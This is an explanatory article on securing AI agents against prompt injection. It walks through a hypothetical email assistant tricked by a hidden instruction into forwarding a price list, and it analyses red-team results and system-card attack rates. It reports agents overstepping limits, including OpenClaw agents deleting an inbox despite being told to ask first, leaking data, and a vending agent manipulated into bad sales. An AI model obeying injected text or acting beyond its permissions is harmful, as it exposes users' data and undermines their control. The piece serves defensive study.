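# Layered security for deployed AI applications

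## What is a deployed AI application, and what can go wrong in it?

An AI application is software that connects a language model to data sources, tools, users and ordinary code. Examples include customer-service chatbots that answer from a company's manuals, coding assistants, and programs that read and answer email. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. The code around it does everything else, such as fetching a document or sending a message.

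Security researchers therefore look at more than the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, document search, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as parts of a "large language model system". They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a program with permission to change a database. It helps to distinguish the model, the application that calls it, and the wider system in which the application runs, which includes mail servers, file stores, user accounts, outside suppliers and staff.

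### An email assistant, and one request through it

A hypothetical company gives its staff an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's internal files and sends mail. For illustration, assume it handles 10 million messages a year from outside the company, and 100 of those carry an attack. That is about 27,000 messages a day and an attack roughly twice a week, or one attack in every 100,000 messages. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 planted instructions, which happens to be about the same proportion. Because the scan covered web pages rather than email, it is weak evidence of how often attackers write to any one company.

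Suppose an employee types a request to answer a supplier's latest email with the delivery dates from the company's files. The request then travels like this:

1. The application's code assembles the model's input. It joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and a description of each tool on offer.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a request that surrounding software do something. This one asks for the supplier's latest email.
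3. The application fetches the email, adds its text to the input and runs the model again.
4. The model produces a second tool call, for a file search. The application runs the search under some account's permissions and adds the results to the input.
5. The model produces a third tool call, with a recipient and a finished message. The application hands the message to the mail server, which delivers it.
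6. The model writes a short confirmation, and the application shows it to the employee.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same arrangement. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, with the code running "on the application side". Ordinary code therefore stands between every request from the model and its effect, and that code can check or refuse the request. The loop also means that the model receives everything it works from as text in one input: the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the supplier's email, and even the descriptions of the tools.

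An agent is an AI application in which the model carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. The assistant is an agent because its model chooses which actions to take and in what order.

### Five kinds of failure

The assistant can fail in at least five ways, which differ in who or what sets the failure off.

1. A user obtains harmful output. An employee gets the assistant to write a fraudulent message in the name of the company's bank, by passing the job off as a training exercise.
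2. Outside content carries instructions. A stranger's email includes a sentence telling the assistant to find the price list and send it to an outside address, and the assistant does so.
3. The model errs or oversteps with no attacker. An employee asks for draft replies to look over, and the assistant sends them.
4. Ordinary software, access or configuration is faulty. The file search runs under an account that can open every folder, so anyone who asks about pay receives the salary files.
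5. A component changes, or an attacker compromises it. The company installs an update to the package behind the send-mail tool, and the new version copies every message to a criminal's server.

Harmful output usually results from a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The attacker in this case is the user. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) classifies these users separately because they hold valid credentials and work inside the permitted interface. Defences that keep outsiders off a network don't stop these users.

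AI applications can fail without an attacker. In February 2026, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, described how agents built with OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer, deleted her entire inbox although she had told them to pause and ask first. The same workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox. Yue tentatively blamed the size of the real inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When a long session fills the space available for the model's input, the software compresses the existing content to make room, and an instruction to ask first can be lost. Nobody seems to have confirmed this explanation. The case does show that an instruction in the prompt is weaker protection than a control that blocks a tool until the user approves, because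 the deletion tool worked without Yue's approval even though her instruction was clear.

The salary-file failure can happen even when the model works properly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that document search can leak private material even with a safe underlying model, because users may retrieve files they have no right to see. Making the model less likely to repeat its training data would not help, since the problem is in the file permissions.

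The compromised component has a close real parallel. Someone published a package called "postmark-mcp", which posed as a tool from the email company Postmark for connecting AI assistants to its service. According to Postmark, the publisher built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A company that inspected an earlier version when first installing the package would have found nothing wrong. Components also change without malice, as when a supplier replaces one version of a model with another and the assistant's behaviour shifts. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage of a system's life because they often spread automatically, without manual review.

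These failures combine. An instruction planted by a stranger does far more damage if the file search can open every folder, and a careless configuration may do no harm for years until someone plants such an instruction.

How often each occurs is hard to establish. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, drew on thousands of real incidents for the latest edition of its list for language-model applications. Practitioners ranked planted instructions, or prompt injection, first. They moved excessive agency, OWASP's term for a model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have, from sixth place to third. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, injection would not make the top ten on raw incident counts, whereas misinformation, meaning false output that someone believes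 and acts on, ranks among the leading threats. OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had yet tried injection, or if victims never noticed the leak.

### Prompt injection, step by step

The planted-instruction attack is called prompt injection. It occurs when a model treats untrusted text in its input as instructions. Willison proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after the engineer Riley Goodside showed how little the attack required. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that contained instructions to ignore the translation request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt.

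Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, emails, web pages and the results of tool calls. The model should follow the instructions in s and u, and treat d only as material to work on. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and puts hostile text in u. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who gets hostile text into d and may never use the application.

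An indirect injection against the email assistant could run as follows.

1. The attacker writes to the company with a plausible question about an invoice. Further down, perhaps in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph addressed to the assistant, asking it to find next year's price list and forward it to a given address.
2. The mail server accepts the message. It contains no virus and no suspicious attachment, only English.
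3. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The application copies the message into the model's input, next to the system prompt and the employee's request.
4. The model produces a tool call for a file search, just as it would if the employee had asked for the price list.
5. The application runs the search, because the call is well formed and the account has permission, and adds the price list to the input.
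6. The model produces a call to the send-mail tool with the attacker's address in it. The application sends the mail.
7. The employee reads a tidy summary of the morning's messages.

The attacker needed no password, and every piece of ordinary software did what its programmers meant it to do.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are easily confused, and the literature distinguishes them in different ways. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two overlap but neither contains the other. They define a jailbreak by its aim, which is to defeat the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user. The difference matters in practice. No model's training teaches it that forwarding a price list is wrong, since the act is harmful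 only because of who asked for it. A model could therefore refuse every dangerous request in a safety test and still send the list.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language in which programs put queries to a database. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL:

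`select * from users where username = '` + input + `'`

When a visitor types an ordinary name, the database looks it up. But if the visitor types `'; drop table users;`, the quotation mark ends the name early. The database then treats the rest of the text as a command instead of data, and deletes the table.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a fixed template, `select * from users where username = ?`, and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database works out the structure of the query from the template alone, so the input can only fill the gap, whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that SQL injection was not solved by getting better at recognising malicious queries.

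In 2022 Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with instructions in one slot and data in another. One version of GPT-3 already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

English has no grammar that separates commands from data, as a database language does, and a model's training teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers label each part of the input by its source, such as system, user or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how models represent those labels internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the label from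 the model's internal activity. When they then gave the model text that read like a user's request but was labelled as tool output, the probes classed it mostly as user text. This suggests that writing style, which an attacker controls, can outweigh the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least confusion of this kind and 70% where they found the most.

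*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into a shared space with no enforced separation between them. The theorem does not establish how rare successful injections can become, and it places no limit on what code outside the model can block.

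In December 2025, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C grants that the two look alike but argues that the likeness is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect the same kind of fix. A language model does not distinguish between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training a model to prioritise real instructions, or marking which passages are data, tries to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

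The phrase adapts an older idea in computer security. A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy) describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using when it opened a file. The email assistant is in the same position when it uses the company's permissions to open the price list for a stranger.

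Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was to give the compiler, for each file, a token that both identified the file and carried the right to write to it, so that users could pass on only the rights they already held. David C argues that no equivalent remedy exists for a language model, because it cannot reliably distinguish between the parties it acts for. That seems right about the model itself. But Hardy's remedy worked by changing which authority the compiler held at each moment, without improving the compiler's judgment, and application code can do something similar for a model that remains just as easy to deceive. David C likewise recommends design rules that limit the model's powers, and warns that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

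### Protections, and the risk that remains

Companies that deploy such applications mostly rely on alignment training, red-teaming and conventional controls. Alignment training is meant to make a model follow its developer's and user's legitimate intentions and refuse harmful requests. Usually, people or other models compare possible answers, and further training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Batzolis and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary evaluation, which measures what a system can do rather than how it holds up under attack. Conventional controls are the measures that any business software needs, such as logins, file permissions, encryption, software updates and activity logs.

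Many conventional controls, such as file permissions, are deterministic. Ordinary code outside the model enforces a rule and gives the same decision on the same input. A model's trained refusals are probabilistic controls, which work most of the time. Red-teaming doesn't block anything itself, so it lowers risk only if someone fixes the problems the testers find.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen protections are in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *residual risk* gives several similar definitions, which differ mainly in whether they refer to security measures, controls or risk responses in general. David C counts prompt injection as a residual risk that no product or appliance will remove. For the email assistant, part of the residual risk is the share of the 100 yearly attacks that still get through, weighted by the harm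 each one does. The rest comes from problems unrelated to those attacks, such as the drafts sent too early, the salary files open to everyone and the bad update. A company has to estimate all of this risk before it can decide whether to accept it.

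## How much protection comes from the model's own training?

Training affects one step in the assistant's loop, when the model has read its input and produces the next piece of text. If a stranger emails to ask for the price list, a well-trained model usually continues with the summary and doesn't produce the tool call. Developers can measure how often this happens, and Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal of data on it in 2026.

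### How training makes a model resist

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Alignment training usually uses reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests and scoring refusals highly. They also need harmless requests that look similar, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

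Model developers train models to rank instructions by source in much the same way. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The application developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool should not redirect the model at all. If the system prompt tells the email assistant never to send price lists outside the company and an employee asks it to do so anyway, the answer that follows the system prompt gets the higher score in training.

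To protect against injected text, Anthropic plants hostile instructions in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising and ignoring them, even when they sound official or urgent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to generate attacks, rewarding it for prompts that made other models break higher-priority instructions, and then used those prompts to train GPT-5.6. One of GPT-Red's techniques, Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

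All of this only changes probabilities. Training looks for weights θ that maximize the average score E[r(x, y)], where x is an input from the training examples, y is the output of a model with weights θ, and r is the score. The average can be nearly perfect even if the model often fails on particular inputs, and an attacker chooses the input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests that accompanied the model's release, contains a small example. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, but all the successes were in the same scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. A file server that denies access to a folder has no such weak spots, because its decision doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

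Refusal rates also vary between models. Anthropic tested its coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each ten times without extra safeguards. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.82% of the permitted ones. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, refused more of the malicious requests (92.37%) but helped with only 91.55% of the permitted ones. Developers can get a model to refuse more malicious requests if they accept that it will also turn away more honest users, and they have to choose the balance.

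### Attack rates in Anthropic's system cards

Press coverage of Anthropic's browser agent has cited rates of 31.5%, 0.5% and 0%, but this series doesn't show how quickly the models themselves improved. The first two figures are both for Opus 4.8, and VentureBeat took them from that model's May 2026 card. The rate was 31.5% without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0% comes from the July card and is for Opus 5 with safeguards.

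Each figure is a share of attempts. Professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The attacker made ten attempts in each, 1,290 in all, and a program checked whether the injected action took place. The safeguards in the July card are called auto mode. One part scans incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

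The July card also covers coding and computer use. Shade, an automated tool from the security-testing company Gray Swan, made 200 attack attempts in each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. The scanner was the only added safeguard in those two tests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models set to reason before answering.

| Model | Browser, model alone | Browser, auto mode | Coding, model alone | Coding, scanner | Computer use, model alone | Computer use, scanner |
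|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

In a like-for-like browser comparison, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. This large improvement comes from the model itself. Both models look worse when measured by scenario, with at least one attack working in 81 of the 129 environments against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. The difference between the two measures is larger in coding, where only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The attempt rate is a better guide to the risk from an attacker who tries once and gives up, while the scenario rate is better for one who keeps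 rewriting the attack.

Progress between generations has not been steady. In the browser test, VentureBeat reports 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, the later and more capable Mythos model, was at 29.7%, while Sonnet 5 did better than all three. So greater general ability does not always bring greater resistance. Resistance probably depends more on how much training a model gets against this kind of attack, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

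A good result on one surface (the kind of environment an agent works in) does not predict a good result on another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported the best score yet on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan, and the model also did well in coding. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface. Reasoning before answering also has no consistent effect. It cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

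The auto-mode column shows that much of the protection comes from safeguards outside the model. Opus 4.8 is far easier to deceive than Opus 5, but with auto mode on, only one attack in 1,290 succeeded against it, compared with none against Opus 5. Nearly all of the weaker model's protection came from the safeguards. They also seem to have improved between the two cards, since the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 0.5% in May to 0.08% in July.

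The safeguards belong to Anthropic's own products, such as its browser extension. VentureBeat points out that the model ships without them on the API, which other companies' software uses to call it. If the invented company built its email assistant on the API, the columns for the model alone would apply. Suppose each of the year's 100 attacks were a single attempt. If the browser rates carried over to email, about 32 would succeed against Opus 4.8, four against Opus 5 and one against Sonnet 5. At the coding rates, seven would succeed against Opus 4.8 and fewer than one against each of the other two. Nobody knows which rates are closer to the truth for an assistant that reads mail and searches files, so the company would have to test its own.

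Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the most powerful in the world. Given what happened between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, a buyer should look up the injection results for the exact model and surface instead of assuming the newest model is the safest.

### OpenAI's results, and why companies are hard to compare

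OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. TechRepublic gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol when GPT-Red attacked through the chat. When the hostile text arrived through tools, 3.77% of attacks succeeded, roughly 75 times the rate for chat. Part of the reason may be that a user's attempt to overrule the developer is a fairly clear conflict between two labelled sources, whereas an agent has to use the content of an email or web page to do its job, and the hostile text is mixed in with that content. The email assistant mostly faces indirect attacks.

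OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its predecessor, Sol, resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Comparing 0.21% with Anthropic's 3.70% would mean very little, because the two companies used different attackers, tasks and ways of counting. Even the ranking of OpenAI's own models depends on the test. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, did best, with 2.94% of attacks succeeding, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. The order is reversed in the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reports, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

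Anthropic and OpenAI both use Gray Swan's benchmark, but with different sets of attacks. Anthropic's results come from 1,130 selected attacks and OpenAI's from 1,810, including some from a later round. Sol scores 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's, with 15 attempts in both cases, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. The fairest comparison available is between Opus 5 and Sol on Anthropic's set, where they score 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may have had some, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude.

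Figures from a single company can also be hard to compare, because its tests change. Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5, or 1.4% with improved safeguards, and 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.5 test used a different attacker, with 100 attempts per environment, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 is easier to attack.

Google has published less. VentureBeat found that Google's launch material for Gemini 3 claimed stronger resistance without giving a number. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, provides some outside evidence on Gemini 4. It reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for ones that work, but even one successful attack shows that a model is not immune.

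### Could better models be enough?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the optimistic reading, and there is a serious argument behind it. Attack success rates against the model alone have fallen about tenfold or more within months, at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have retired older injection tests because their models had nearly perfect scores. Some of this improvement seems to generalise. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, a related problem, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at high rates.

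The tests are also harsher than ordinary use in some respects. Anthropic notes that its attackers work directly on the test scenarios and get many attempts, whereas a real attacker does not know how the target is set up and risks detection with every new try. Outer layers also have drawbacks, since approval requests slow people down, filters block legitimate work, and somebody has to maintain them all. A resistant model protects every application built on it, including those whose owners would never have added other defenses. If 0.21% were the true rate for the email assistant, the 100 yearly attacks would produce one success about every five years, and a company might reasonably accept that. The impossibility theorem for prompt injection does not rule out such a low rate, because it sets no minimum.

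A weakness in this argument is that its best-known evidence comes from testing the model together with other layers of defense. The Decoder reports that the zero success rate holds only with auto mode on. Without it, about one attempt in 27 against Opus 5 succeeded.

Zero successes in 129 environments is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all environments, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 randomly chosen ones, since (1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05. These environments are not a random sample of what attackers will try next year. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may handle familiar patterns and fail on new ones. Its own coding test has this problem to a small degree, because Shade developed its attacks against earlier models and then used them on Opus 5. Attacks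 developed against Opus 5 might have worked better.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the outside security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), reports that attacks on Anthropic's coding agent succeeded 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. A commissioned test of 72 scenarios had found no successes. Neither result establishes the true rate, but the difference shows that a persistent attacker who picks the target can succeed far more often than the published range suggests. Success rates also climb with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

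On balance, developers can now rely on better models for more of the protection. For an assistant that can only summarise public web pages, the low attack success rate achieved through training may well be enough, since a successful attack gains the attacker little. The email assistant can read internal files and send mail to anyone, so one successful attack in five years could cost more than the outer layers do. In a mild example of what can happen when an agent has real powers, GPT-Red got OpenAI's vending-machine agent, Vendy, to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

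### What training cannot supply

Even if training stopped a model from ever following a stranger's instructions, it could not supply each customer's access rules, such as who may read the salary files. A supplier trains the model once for thousands of customers, while each customer keeps its permissions in its own account directory and updates them whenever someone joins, leaves or changes roles. The application can include the current rules in the prompt, but the model may misinterpret them. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against what the signed-in user is authorised to do.

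OpenAI tested how models cope with such rules in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks were deliberately confusing, with vague instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. Sol leaked data in 14.1% of cases and Astra in 4.3%. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's barely changed, at 4.5%. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions more, from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Instructions help, but a failure rate of a few per cent is high for an assistant that employees use all day, even if ordinary tasks are easier than these.

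The model's training also can't protect against faulty or malicious code. The package that copied users' emails to an outside server did so after the model had produced a correct tool call, and nothing in the model's input would have shown what the code did next.

Training also can't guarantee the right answer when a harmful request looks legitimate. A member of the security team might ask the assistant for a fake message from the company's bank to use in next week's staff exercise, and a dishonest employee might type exactly the same words. If the rest of the input is also the same, the model is equally likely to refuse either request, however good its training. Similarly, an email asking for the price list to be sent to a new address may come from a real customer or a thief. Telling these cases apart requires information from another source, such as a record of planned exercises or a list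 of verified addresses.

### The effect on each kind of failure

1. A user obtains harmful output. Training does the most here, and for many applications it is the main protection. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks with nothing else in place. Requests with a believable excuse remain the hard part.
2. Outside content carries instructions. Training makes success rarer, by a factor of eight or so between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the browser test. It does not limit the damage once an attack works, which depends on what the assistant can read and send.
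3. The model errs or oversteps with no attacker. The effect is real but incomplete. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, without the written policy, the overall rate of harmful outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra.
4. Ordinary software, access or configuration is faulty. There is almost no effect. A cautious model might hesitate to read out a colleague's salary, but the file search would already have handed it over.
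5. A component changes, or an attacker compromises it. Training does nothing about a malicious package, and the model is itself a component that changes. A company that moved its browser agent from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 would have installed a newer model and, going by Anthropic's test without safeguards, raised the attack success rate from 5.9% to 29.7%.

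## What does a red-team test show, and how long does the result hold?

A red-team test produces a list of attacks that worked and usually a success rate. Each attack on the list proves that the application can fail in that way. The rate is harder to interpret because it depends on who attacked, how often they tried and which parts of the application they attacked. A later change to the application can also make the rate wrong.

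### Who attacks, and what they attack

The cheapest method is to replay a fixed set of known attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. Because the attacks stay the same, this is a good way to catch a new version that is worse than the old one, but it is much less useful for judging resistance to new attacks. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's known attacks against connectors, which link a model to outside services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If those scores are shares of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

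An automated search generates an attack and uses the model's response to write a better one. The test result depends heavily on how good the search is. In a computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched on resisted every attack from an early version of Shade, an automated attack tool. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version. Anthropic reported that 28.0% of its single attempts succeeded against the same model, and that it succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of the scenarios.

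Human testers are slower and cost more, but they think of attacks that programs miss. In 2026 Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking several companies' models in 12 scenarios. The organisers hid which model was which. They accepted at most one successful attack per person for each scenario and model, so nobody could inflate the count by repeating an attack.

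A red-team result also depends on whether the testers attack a model or a whole application. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it included a feature of its products that has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer any request a classifier flags as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology. In the coding test, 9.26% of injection attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it worked. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have looked almost perfect, while customers would have got much weaker protection because the safeguard against misuse made injection easier.

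The most useful test of the email assistant runs on a copy of the whole application, with the real prompt, tools and permissions but dummy files. The testers send it hostile emails and count the messages that leave the mail server.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the company's testers send 300 different hostile emails to the copy and none works. If each email has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

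p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the true success rate were above about 1%, a test would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. When no attack succeeds, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

An upper bound of 1% still allows for an average of one successful attack a year, because the assistant receives 100 attacks a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or one success in ten years, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

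The trials also have to be independent, but attacks tend to succeed in clusters. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, 3.70% of 1,290 attempts succeeded, which is about 48. If those successes had been independent, they would have occurred in about 40 of the 129 environments, but they occurred in only 11. So when no attempt succeeds with the safeguards on, the 2.3% upper bound worked out earlier from the 129 environments is safer than the 0.23% bound obtained by wrongly counting 1,290 independent trials. Similarly, the company may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one hostile email than from the first one.

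The other condition is that the test attacks resemble the ones the deployed application will face. If they don't, no formula can correct the result. For example, a test with three hundred clumsy emails gives an upper bound only on the success rate of similarly clumsy emails.

### When the attacker tries again

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

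1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, that comes to 63%. The table compares the formula with published results, most of them from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Opus 4.6. The two results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
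| Opus 5, Gray Swan injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, another Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, another Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

The published figure is lower every time. Rounding explains only part of the gap in the first row, since even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If every attack works in one scenario and none works in another, the average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that two attempts will break 75% of scenarios. The real figure stays at 50%, however often the attacker tries.

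The last row is close to that extreme, since a single scenario accounted for every success against Opus 5. For Opus 4.6, 78.6% is 11 scenarios out of 14. A 22.7% success rate in each of those 11 scenarios and no successes in the other three would produce both published figures, though the actual rates were probably less uniform.

These percentages are also imprecise, because there are only 14 scenarios and each counts for 7.1 percentage points. In Anthropic's computer-use results for Opus 4.8, the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when the safeguards were switched on, because a single attempt out of 200 happened to succeed in one scenario. Even if the 14 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, which they aren't, a result of 11 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share from 49% to 95%.

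A company that knows only the success rate for one attempt can use the formula to get a pessimistic estimate for an attacker who keeps sending attacks of the same quality. The estimate is no longer pessimistic if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who adapt to each defence. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

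The twelve defences were of four types. Three defences changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three trained the model on examples of attacks. Four were separate classifiers that screened text for attacks. The last two relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

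The team used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes of wording make the desired output more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that work.
- Search keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the promising ones.
- Human red-teaming took the form of an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

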